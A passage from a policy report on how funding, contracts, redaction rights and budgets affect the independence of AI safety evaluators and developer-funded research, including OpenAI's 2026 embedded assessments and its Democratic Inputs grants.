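| Transluce | Allows it, but had received none directly in 2025 | Takes them and discloses them in the research that uses them | Takes them | Refuses funding that carries it | Nobody who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, evaluates its systems | Publishes developers' and their staff's share of revenue each year, and relevant conflicts with each evaluation |

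What these policies cover depends on how they define funders. IAPS's ban on for-profit money doesn't clearly cover a grant from the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, so IAPS would have to decide whether the grant threatened its independence. Transluce explicitly names the foundation as an AI developer, but it counts donors as developers' employees only if they held the job when they gave. The published figure would therefore exclude a donation from an engineer who had recently resigned, even if the engineer still held a large amount of company stock. This could matter a good deal, since employees of OpenAI and Anthropic supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025.

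Partnership on AI relies on its own governance to protect its independence. Its board has equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofits. The directors have no say over the results of individual projects, but they approve the overall research framework, so companies share control of the agenda. The organisation's rule that corporate money must come as unrestricted gifts applies only to "primary" funding, so companies could also give smaller sums on other terms.

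A strict funding policy doesn't guarantee that an organisation controls what it publishes. In June 2026 METR, which refuses money from developers and their staff, tested an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under a non-disclosure agreement. In a note on its independence, METR (2026) said that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR had given a developer a power over its text that Transluce's policy would not let Transluce give any funder. It did so in return for access, which a policy on donations doesn't cover. METR deserves credit for disclosing the condition at the top of the report, where readers could take it into account.

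### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Some evaluators have tried to write common rules through the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). In September 2026, after the heads of several developers called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, the forum published an open letter. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, GovAI and Transluce.

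The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) covers four matters that bear directly on independence:

- **Ownership.** Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- **Other business.** The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- **Payment.** The evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.
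- **Editorial control.** The evaluator should keep full control of its text. The company may ask for redactions for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

The condition on payment rules out a bonus for a good result, but it would allow a flat fee, which could still encourage favourable findings in the hope of renewal. The signatories evidently saw this, because they also want protection from retaliation, including "funding mechanisms" that would keep money coming after an unflattering report. They don't specify who would pay or how. They also leave "significant" open, so a small consulting contract might or might not count.

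The letter cites AEF-1 as one example of such conditions. AEF-1 has a checklist for evaluators to complete for each evaluation. Section 2.2 requires that the company whose system is tested did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and Transluce wrote its policy with this requirement in mind. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including any shares that a competitor of the tested company owns in the evaluator.

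The letter is stricter than section 2.2 on ownership. It would exclude an evaluator owned or governed by any frontier AI company, while section 2.2 concerns only the company under test.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, lead author of the 2025 paper on industry influence discussed earlier, published a two-part critique of the forum. The first part concerned the forum members' ties to the AI industry, and people involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1. The second part, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes.

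According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of the conflicts of interest in the following invented case. A co-founder of an AI company leaves, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and sets up an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and the father's charity funds the evaluation organisation. While the co-founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also worries that a harsh report would lose him future evaluations.

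The objection about employment is well founded, because the checklist asks only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the tested company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

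Bak-Coleman also gives real examples. When METR assessed Anthropic before its stock market listing, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures METR published with the assessment, so METR seems to have volunteered this information. In another case, a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published safety documentation for GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model. Neither example shows that anyone softened a finding.

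Section 2.4 of AEF-1 already requires disclosure of relevant conflicts, and a pending job offer could fairly count as one. But a checklist is most useful for conflicts that people fail to notice or would rather not mention, and a question about the past four years would be easy to add. It wouldn't have to exclude former employees, who may know the systems best. Two American heart associations, for example, let guideline panel members with conflicts join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

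The objection about competitors is right about section 2.2, which would let OpenAI control an evaluator that was testing Anthropic as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake that OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman's example is weaker because, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't establish that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. The forum's letter would exclude an evaluator that a competitor governed, so copying its wording into AEF-1 would close most of the gap in section 2.2.

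Dependence on future access is harder to fix, because disclosing that an evaluator hopes to be invited again doesn't remove the loss it expects if it isn't (*A* in the earlier model). The letter's condition on retaliation comes closest to addressing this, but it mentions lawsuits and funding and does not promise a critical evaluator a place in the next round. A developer could decline to invite a critical evaluator back and give ordinary reasons for the decision.

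The last objection is that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, like the father in the invented case. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts might cover a donor whose fortune depends on the company being tested, if the evaluator knows about it. Transluce's policy has a similar gap, since it requires disclosure of funding from developers and their current employees but doesn't mention investors or former employees. A rule covering every donor's portfolio would be intrusive and hard to check, so asking only about large donors with large holdings would be more practical.

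### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what a developer asks of outside testers, and includes excerpts from its contracts. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in cash, API credits or both, though some decline it. No payment depends on the results. As written, these terms meet the forum's condition on payment.

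OpenAI's terms for testers give them much less control over publication. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says this review is to check confidentiality and factual accuracy, which would be a modest power, but the contract excerpt gives it a broader one. A tester may use the work for research or academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. The excerpt does not limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse.

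The definition of confidential information is also broad. It covers the tester's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model therefore has a better claim to publish if OpenAI releases the model before that date, but needs permission if OpenAI shelves it or keeps it for internal use. Under another excerpt, secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

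The contract is worded more like a purchase than a grant. The tester is a "supplier" who performs "services", and under some agreements OpenAI licenses the work back to the tester, which implies that OpenAI owned it first. Under the British grant, the researcher owns the results and licenses them to the funder. Terms like OpenAI's would be a serious warning sign in a grant for independent policy research, though they are not sinister in a contract for testing an unreleased product.

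Testers have published under these terms, including METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, whose reports OpenAI lists. This shows that OpenAI does approve publication, but not how drafts changed during review or whether any tester gave up on publishing.

### The embedded assessments of November 2026

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Later that month, the company published its principles for such work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. Allowing time to fix a security hole is easy to justify, but it also lets the company see the results before publication, which carries the risks described earlier.

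OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, planned to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce published enough of its terms to allow a comparison with the forum's letter.

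| Condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| No payment that depends on findings | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Full editorial control | Editorial control, but no published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions only to protect a short list of interests | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and "other non-public information" |
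| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Direct communication with the board | The full, unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The terms meet the conditions on payment and the board but fall short on the other three. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. The restriction on internal models may be the most serious, because a company often has not released its newest and least tested systems. OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

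In return, Transluce can publish much about the restrictions, and will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of Apollo's agreement. These rights improve on the contract excerpts from 2025, which made the terms confidential.

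The assessors' financial arrangements are not all the same. Transluce takes no payment, although free computing is still support in kind. METR's funding policy would rule out a fee. It is less clear whether Apollo and Goodfire are paid, but either may be, since OpenAI offered payment to every assessor in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

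Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives. Still, a possible takeover creates the same kind of conflict of interest as a pending job offer, on a much larger scale, and a rule about who owns an evaluator today doesn't cover it.

### Redaction and attestation

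Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a monitoring system was off for a weekend during training. Apollo can look for the gap in the system's logs, if its access includes them. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to attest that the system was off. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't report that the system was off, but it can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions.

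The rule is reasonable in that an engineer's passing remark may be wrong. But the request reveals to OpenAI what one of its employees has said, and a small team may easily guess who said it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint would therefore have good reason to stay quiet.

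Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. This only partly answers the criticism, because OpenAI would still decide whether to grant those requests.

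### How the clauses are applied

These documents can't show how the parties use them. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo would allow it to request two redactions from Apollo's reports or two hundred. A clause can also affect what people say without anyone invoking it. An evaluator that expects an argument over a paragraph may leave it out of the first draft, and a British grantee may avoid a critical remark because of a disrepute clause that officials have never used.

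The first public dispute over the pilot came within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Apollo had announced that it would examine training, testing and internal use, but Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one ...". Readers could not have told from the published descriptions alone which scope the assessors would get. That Apollo could complain in public suggests that its right to describe its conditions has some force. The assessors' final reports should give a fuller record of what they asked for and what OpenAI refused.

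## How the budgets are built

A grantee can negotiate good terms and still lose money, because working with a developer takes time that a budget may leave out. In its 2026 call for policy proposals, OpenAI asked for a "simple budget breakdown" covering staff, data, computing and other direct costs. Applicants had 400 words for this and for their timetable, team and outputs. The headings suit an ordinary research grant, but they include no obvious place for rent, and an applicant could easily forget to budget for legal review of the confidentiality agreement or for calls with the funder.

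### A budget, line by line

Suppose the institute that studies accident reporting plans a larger, one-year project. It will sort thousands of public accident reports and ask 200 members of the public which accidents developers should have to disclose. The table shows the project's budget under a conventional grant and under a two-way relationship, in which the developer also supplies $30,000 in API credits, its internal accident log and regular contact. All the prices are assumptions.

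| Line | Basis | Conventional grant | Two-way relationship (cash only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 1.5 posts at $150,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| Participants | 200 people at $150 each, for recruitment and payment | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Computing | Sorting the reports with an AI model | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Legal review | A grant letter, or terms on secrecy, data and publication | $2,000 | $12,000 |
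| Outside peer review | Three reviewers at $1,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Publication | Editing, design and release of data | $8,500 | $8,500 |
| Time with the developer | 216 hours of staff time | None | $18,000 |
| Indirect costs | 15% of the lines above | $42,000 | $45,000 |
| **Total** | | **$322,000** | **$345,000** |

A conventional grant would have no budget line for time with the developer and would need much less legal review. The 216 hours consist of twelve monthly calls, each taking three people four hours apiece including preparation, two policy briefings at 18 hours each, and 36 hours on an interim report. The total is 12% of a researcher's 1,800-hour working year.

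The two-way version needs $23,000 more in cash, even though the credits cut the computing bill. A developer offering $322,000 plus $30,000 in credits would appear more generous than a foundation offering $322,000, but the institute would have less left for research. The institute might still accept the developer's offer to get the accident log, but it should know how much the log costs.

OpenAI's earlier grants for public input into AI rules show that contact between funder and grantees can be substantial. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), OpenAI gave the teams hands-on guidance and encouraged them to document their work in "process cards" and "run reports". The teams also presented their work at a demonstration day for OpenAI staff and outside researchers. The documentation helped teams combine their prototypes, but it took time to write.

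Grantees can also easily underestimate the cost of participants. Each team selected under OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) received $100,000 and had to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report about 14 weeks after selection. A team that spent the whole grant on participants would have had $200 for each. A team that employed two researchers for the 14 weeks at $150,000 a year each and charged 15% for indirect costs would have had about $12 per participant for recruitment and payment. Some teams may have had cheaper staff or other funding.

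A small participant budget can also affect the findings. OpenAI reported that most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide, and that some found that online recruits were more optimistic about AI. A team that can only afford to recruit the people who are easiest to reach online may therefore get answers that favour the developer, even if no one intended it.

Peer review and publication cost the same in both columns, but they need more protection in the two-way version. If the developer pays reviewers directly, it may also end up choosing them. The institute would do better to hold that money itself, along with enough to publish the report if the relationship ends early.

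### Indirect costs

The 15% indirect cost rate in the table is an assumption. It matches the rate that US government grant rules, as revised in 2024, let recipients charge on most of their direct costs if they have no negotiated rate. Private funders can set any rate. In its call, OpenAI named no rate and did not say whether applicants could include indirect costs.

An organisation's real shared costs may be higher than the amount the developer pays towards them. If the institute's shared costs are 30% of direct costs, the two-way project needs $90,000 for rent, accounting and management, but the developer pays only $45,000. Other donors have to cover the remaining $45,000, which is more than the added legal fees and meetings cost together. Epoch AI sets its contract prices to avoid this kind of subsidy.

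The allowance for indirect costs also depends on what the percentage applies to. Fifteen percent of direct costs is about 13% of the total grant, so a funder that allows "15% of the grant" offers slightly more. A grantee can sometimes recover part of the difference by charging identifiable work, such as a bookkeeper's hours on the project, as a direct cost. It can't charge the same hours twice, and some funders won't accept such charges.

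### What OpenAI's 2026 grants could pay for

OpenAI's $1 million in cash for 14 policy projects averages about $71,400 each, and OpenAI expects the projects to run for six months. If indirect costs are 15% of direct costs, about $62,100 of the average grant is left for direct costs. A researcher who costs $150,000 a year, including benefits, costs $75,000 for six months. The average grant therefore covers about 83% of that six-month cost, with nothing left for participants, lawyers, reviewers or publication. Setting aside $10,000 for those expenses reduces the share to 69%.

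The average grant would cover 1.24 posts at a salary of $100,000 a year and 0.62 at $200,000. The recipients include organisations in Brazil, Singapore, South Korea and Europe as well as the United States, so no single salary fits them all.

Individual awards may also differ from the average. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* promised research grants of up to $100,000. If six projects received the maximum, the other eight would average $50,000. On the original salary assumption, a $100,000 grant would fund 1.16 posts and a $50,000 grant 0.58.

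Some of the projects look much larger than an award of about $71,000 would cover. Windfall Trust plans to expand a network of working groups across the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America. A hospital at the University of São Paulo plans a controlled evaluation of a clinical information system. It seems likely that other money supports at least some of this work, or that the organisations are absorbing part of the cost. For a large think tank, an award of this size is a small part of the budget, and losing it would do little damage. But OpenAI may be associated with a study that others mostly paid for.

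### What API credits are worth

The $30,000 in credits would probably cost the developer less than $30,000 to provide, and they would save the institute only the $10,000 it would otherwise have spent on sorting the reports. The face value, the developer's cost and the institute's saving are all reasonable figures to use for different purposes, but developers normally announce the face value.

Company accounts give a rough idea of what it costs a developer to supply what it sells. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, drew on OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. From those figures, 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI财务数据*, gave OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and listed $6.05 billion paid to Microsoft under cost of revenue, the direct cost of supplying what OpenAI sold. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic,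 Adding It Up* put Microsoft's share of that cost at about 81%. Together these figures imply a total cost of revenue of about $7.5 billion, or 57 cents per dollar of sales.

At that rate, the institute's $30,000 in credits would cost OpenAI about $17,000. The full $1 million in credits for the policy grants would cost it about $570,000, bringing the cost of the whole programme to about $1.57 million, not $2 million. OpenAI promised "up to" $1 million in credits, so the cost falls further if grantees leave some unused.

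Anthropic's figures are in the same range. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculated that the company earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the quarter ending June 2026, or 48 cents of cost per dollar of revenue. That cost includes training new models, so serving customers must have cost less. The investment research site Sacra put revenue at $1.72 per dollar spent in the next quarter, or 58 cents of cost per dollar of revenue, and warned that this ratio does not establish a profit margin on what Anthropic sells.

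These are averages across a company's products, and a particular grant could cost much more or less. If the developer has idle machines, the credits cost it little more than electricity. If it is short of capacity, the credits may displace paying customers or require it to buy expensive extra computing. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed its lower third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing, so it isn't safe to assume that a developer has spare capacity.

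Credits can't pay a researcher. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), holders can't exchange credits for money, transfer them or use them for anything except the service for which OpenAI issued them. Credits expire after a year unless OpenAI specifies otherwise when it issues them, and OpenAI can suspend a balance when it suspends the user's account. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* adds that the company can't extend the expiry date of a credit grant. Under Anthropic's *Credit terms*, credits also have no cash value and can't be refunded or transferred. The institute could not sell its $20,000 of surplus credits or give them to another nonprofit, and if the study started several months late, the rest might expire before the institute could use them.

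Credits are more useful for some projects than others. Among OpenAI's grantees, Nanyang Technological University is building AI agents to simulate how households respond to government payments, and computing may be one of its main costs. The Tax Foundation is writing a white paper with supporting calculations, and probably needs far more money for salaries than for computing.

Credits also tie a study's methods to one supplier. Once the institute has written instructions for the developer's model and checked the results by hand, it would have to repeat much of that work to switch models. Other researchers who want to reproduce the study have to pay for the same model, if the developer still offers it. The model might also classify its own developer's accidents more leniently than a competitor's, and the institute could not detect this bias using that model alone.

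The two-way budget therefore includes $2,000 for computing, to run a fifth of the reports through another supplier's model. If the two models disagree often, the institute will need human reviewers or a larger cash budget. A grantee could reasonably ask the developer to pay for this check in cash, since the developer's credits can't be used on another supplier's model.

### How credits appear in the accounts

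A 2020 accounting update, ASU 2020-07, requires US nonprofits to show donated "nonfinancial assets", such as buildings, supplies, intangible assets and services, separately from cash gifts. API credits would probably count as nonfinancial assets. According to Deloitte's *FASB Issues Guidance on Not-for-Profit Entities’ Presentation*, a nonprofit must report these gifts on their own line in its statement of activities, broken down by type. For each type, it must disclose whether it used or sold the assets, which programmes they served, any donor restrictions and how it valued them.

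In the institute's case, the note might list $30,000 of API credits, used in the accident-reporting study, restricted to the developer's models and valued at the developer's published prices. After the update, nonprofits still measure such gifts at fair value, which depends on the market and not on what the asset is worth to the recipient. So the institute might have to report something close to $30,000 even if it needed only $10,000 of computing. The credits have value in the accounts even though the institute can't sell them, because the rules provide for assets that donors have forbidden the recipient to sell.

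Donated medicines raised a similar problem. Wipfli's *Answering FAQs around ASU 2020-07 and contributed nonfinancial assets* describes a concern that nonprofits were overvaluing donated drugs to look larger and more efficient. A research organisation with $500,000 in cash and $500,000 in credits could likewise present itself as a $1 million organisation, although the credits don't allow it to employ more people. With the separate line, a careful reader can subtract the credits.

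### How much of the money comes from developers

Funding concentration is the share of revenue that comes from one funder or a group of linked funders. It is easy to calculate once someone has decided which funders are linked, but the result can depend heavily on that decision, as Transluce's figures for 2025 show.

| What counts as developer money | Share of Transluce's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|
| Money from developers as organisations | 0% |
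| Money from OpenAI and its employees | 6% |
| Money from Anthropic and its employees | 32% |
| Money from all developers and their employees | 38% |
| The same, plus former employees and investors | At least 38% |

Transluce took nothing from developers in 2025, but more than a third of its revenue came from people they employ. It deserves credit for publishing the figures that show this. The last row has no exact figure because Transluce's totals leave out those two groups.

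The right definition depends on the kind of influence in question. Anthropic's managers can't cancel a donation that an engineer makes from personal wealth, so the 0% figure is the better measure of whether a company could punish Transluce by withdrawing a grant. But the engineers may own stock in the same company, and a fall in its price could reduce all their donations at once. They may also dislike the same proposed law. For those risks, 32% or 38% is the better measure.

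The number of donors matters too. Thirty-two employees who each supply 1% of revenue are less likely to all stop giving over a single critical report than one employee who supplies 32%. In its policy, Transluce gives the totals but not the number of donors. It also doesn't explain how it would treat shares that Anthropic's matching scheme added to an employee's gift.

A developer's share of an organisation's funding also depends on how credits are counted. Transluce's policy treats them separately, as "non-monetary resources", so its percentages probably exclude them. Suppose an organisation has $1 million in cash revenue, including $200,000 from a developer that also gives it $500,000 in credits. The developer's share is 20% if the credits are excluded, 38% if they count at 57 cents on the dollar, and 47% if they count at face value. None of these methods is wrong, but an organisation should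 say which one it uses and apply it every year.

An organisation can depend heavily on a single funder that isn't an AI developer. Epoch AI gets nearly all the gift money it lists from Coefficient Giving, which protects it from pressure by developers but leaves it badly exposed if Coefficient Giving changes its priorities.

### The public support test

US tax law has its own measure of how concentrated a charity's funding is. A charity that can't show broad enough support may become a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. The main test for charities that rely on donations, set out in the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), requires at least a third of total support over five years to come from the general public, government and other public charities.

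A donor's gifts usually count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support for the five years. Gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities count in full. In the example below, the charity has $10 million in total support, so the 2% limit is $200,000.

| Source over five years | Amount given | Amount that counts as public support |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | $4 million | $200,000 |
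| One private foundation | $3 million | $200,000 |
| Small donors, none giving over $200,000 | $3 million | $3 million |
| **Total** | **$10 million** | **$3.4 million (34%)** |

The charity narrowly passes. If small donors gave $100,000 less, public support would fall to 33.3% of the total, just below the required third. The charity would also fail if the developer gave $1 million more, because public support would rise to only $3.44 million of an $11 million total, or 31%. A charity near the limit may have to raise more from small donors before it can safely accept a larger grant.

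A charity that fails the one-third test can still qualify if it has at least 10% public support and other facts indicate that it is publicly supported, such as a continuing effort to raise money from the public and a board that represents the public's interests. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025) explains that a charity can fall below one-third in a single year as long as its five-year total passes. A new charity doesn't have to meet the test in its first five years, but the IRS advises it to keep a running calculation.

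Charities can also leave out an "unusual grant", a large, unexpected gift that comes from a disinterested donor and would otherwise endanger their status. Regular payments from a developer with a continuing relationship to the charity would fit that exception poorly.

Organisations that sell services may prefer a second test. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, donations and income from activities related to the charity's purpose must together supply more than a third of its support. Investment income and taxable business income together can't exceed a third. An evaluator with many clients might pass this test more easily than the donations test, which excludes charities funded almost entirely by fees.

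None of this is strong evidence of independence from developers. If 20 employees of the developer gave $200,000 each in place of the company's $4 million, their gifts would count in full, and public support would rise from 34% to 72%. The tax rules combine gifts from certain relatives and from businesses that a donor owns or controls, but they don't combine gifts from people just because they have the same employer. The result would be the same if a publicly supported charity passed on $4 million from the developer, as long as the developer had not earmarked it for this recipient.

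API credits may not count in the public support calculation. The instructions exclude donated services and the donated use of equipment or facilities, but don't mention credits. If credits fall into those categories, a charity could depend on a developer for nearly all its computing without any effect on its public support percentage.

### Payment schedules, caps and reserves

There is less published practice to draw on when planning for the loss of a funder. Transluce discloses how much of its funding comes from AI developers and their staff but does not cap that amount. What follows is advice, and its numbers are illustrative.

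Payment schedules can leave an institute short of cash and open to pressure. If a developer paid in arrears, as Britain's DSIT does, and sent the money for the institute's $345,000 project 60 days after the end of each month, the institute would have to find about $86,000 before the first payment arrived. If the developer could also end the grant at six weeks' notice, as DSIT can, the institute would have to cover about six more weeks' pay for a researcher whose contract requires three months' notice.

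Paying the grant in advance solves the research organisation's cash-flow problem. If a developer insists on holding back a final instalment, the agreement should require payment on a fixed date or on publication. Making payment depend on the developer "accepting" the report gives the developer some power over the text, even if another clause promises the organisation editorial control.

Unrestricted money helps cover costs that project grants leave out, including the $45,000 shortfall in the institute's shared costs. All the donations that Transluce received from developers' employees in 2025 were unrestricted. However, an organisation can become more dependent on this money than on a project grant. A project can end when its grant does, but when an unrestricted gift ends, the organisation may have to find other money for the rent and the director's salary. A grantee might therefore accept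 an unrestricted gift but spend it mainly on reserves or temporary work.

The right size for a reserve depends on how long a replacement would take to find:

*Reserve = funder's share of revenue × annual budget × months needed to replace it ÷ 12*

An organisation with a $2 million budget that gets 20% of it from one developer, and expects to need nine months to replace that money, should hold $300,000 in reserve. If developers and their staff together supplied 38%, and might all withdraw their funding over the same recommendation, it would need $570,000. The reserve must be unrestricted money, because donors might not allow a restricted grant to pay for other work.

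The same formula gives a cap on funding from any one source. If the organisation has only $150,000 in reserve, it can survive for nine months after losing a funder that supplies 10% of its revenue, and should be wary of accepting a larger share from any one source. It could set a second, higher cap on developers and their employees as a group. Saving 5% of its budget each year would bring the reserve to $300,000 in a year and a half, and the organisation could then raise the first cap to 20%.

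A reserve gives the organisation time to look for another funder before it has to dismiss anyone, but it doesn't remove the renewal incentive, since the organisation still loses the money if the developer leaves. A developer that wants critical research could help by agreeing at the start to pay for three further months if it decides not to renew. For a grant of $400,000 a year, this would cost $100,000 and reduce the reserve the grantee needs from $300,000 to $200,000.

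## Case report: OpenAI's grants for public input into AI rules

In 2023, OpenAI paid ten outside teams to work out how the public could help write the rules for its models. The programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, is an unusually useful case because OpenAI was funding the design of its own governance, published much of what happened, and has since had three years to act on the results.

### The call and its limits

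OpenAI's nonprofit funded the programme, announcing ten grants of $100,000 each in May 2023. In the call, OpenAI wrote that no single individual, company or country should dictate how AI behaves. It wanted experiments with a "democratic process", meaning one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and decide transparently.

OpenAI limited the grants to questions about how models should behave, such as when a chatbot should give medical, financial or legal advice, and how far it should adapt to a user's tastes. It chose these questions because it could alter a model as a group recommended and compare it with the original. OpenAI acknowledged that the public could also help decide questions about AI's economic effects and who receives its benefits, but left those out.

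The results would not bind OpenAI, "at least for now". OpenAI told applicants that the priority was to develop better methods of reaching answers, more than to answer the policy questions themselves. It also required teams to release their code and other intellectual property under an open-source licence, so competitors could use the methods as freely as OpenAI could. Under the accounting test described earlier, the grants look more like contributions than purchases.

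### Selection and contact

Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for the ten grants, so about 1% succeeded. A joint committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the recipients. According to OpenAI, far more than ten teams were qualified, and the committee picked a range of backgrounds and approaches. The committee, including OpenAI's own staff, therefore had wide discretion. There is no sign that it avoided awkward grantees, and it chose Rappler, a Philippine news organisation led by the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

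Once the work began, the programme was much closer to a two-way relationship than to a conventional grant, where teams might work in isolation and submit a report at the end. At the September 2023 demonstration day, which OpenAI recorded, programme adviser Aviv Ovadya explained that he wanted AI companies to be able to adopt the teams' methods. The "process cards" therefore recorded each method's inputs, outputs and side effects, and where it might fit into an organisation's existing decisions. The cards went into a shared online hub, which Ovadya understood OpenAI staff were starting to get access to.

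OpenAI could therefore see unfinished work several weeks before the public reports were due. This seems fairly harmless, because the teams were going to publish anyway and were not judging OpenAI's safety. The emphasis on adoption may have mattered more. A team that wants a company to use its method has reason to fit it to the company's existing decisions, and little reason to propose that someone else make them.

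### What the teams built

The Collective Dialogues team took two weeks to run a process that it estimates might take six months in peacekeeping. Participants discussed a policy question on an online platform for large groups. AI tools turned the discussion into draft clauses, experts chose among them, and participants voted on the resulting policy.

The team looked for clauses with support in every group, not just a majority overall. Suppose the public consists of two parties of equal size. One clause has the support of 90% of the first party and 46% of the second, while another has 70% and 64%. The first clause has slightly more support overall (68% against 67%), but a method of this kind ranks the second higher because at least 64% of each party supports it.

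At the demonstration day, the team admitted that it couldn't tell whether it had found a good method or just chosen an uncontentious topic, and said it planned to try harder ones. By January 2024 it had worked with American participants to produce guidelines on several subjects, including vaccine information. Every guideline had more than 72% support in each of three groups: Democrats, Independents and Republicans. This partly addresses the team's doubt, but only for the United States.

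The method can override a minority's strong objections, and the figures for support by party don't show this. In every session, a small group felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them. If such people are spread evenly across the parties, a policy they detest can still have high support in each one.

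Generative Social Choice, a team of Harvard researchers, worked on this problem of representing minorities by trying to produce a short list of statements that fairly covers a population's views. Suppose that five statements are to represent 100 people, so any 20 people have a claim to one statement. The list satisfies a condition called *justified representation* if there is no group of 20 people who dislike all five statements but would all have approved of some other statement.

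Justified representation is relatively easy to achieve when the possible statements come from a fixed set. The Harvard team wanted it to hold across every statement that anyone could write. They used a language model to draft statements that a particular group might accept and to predict whether people would approve of a given statement. They showed that the final list satisfies justified representation as long as the model performs both tasks as specified. This requirement is demanding because the model becomes part of the voting system, and someone has to check that it represents people accurately.

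The guarantee also depends on a group's size. A group of eight people out of 100 isn't guaranteed a statement on a list of five, and would be only if the list grew to 13. A list that long might describe public opinion very well, but it isn't a rule for a chatbot, and under the programme's terms OpenAI would still have to choose among the statements.

The Case Law team, based at the University of Washington, started from particular requests instead of general principles. In OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a recorded talk, team member Kevin Feng gave the example of a policy telling a model to consider "both sides" of political issues. That policy doesn't fit a Canadian's request to compare the Green Party's climate policy with those of three other parties, because there are four sides.

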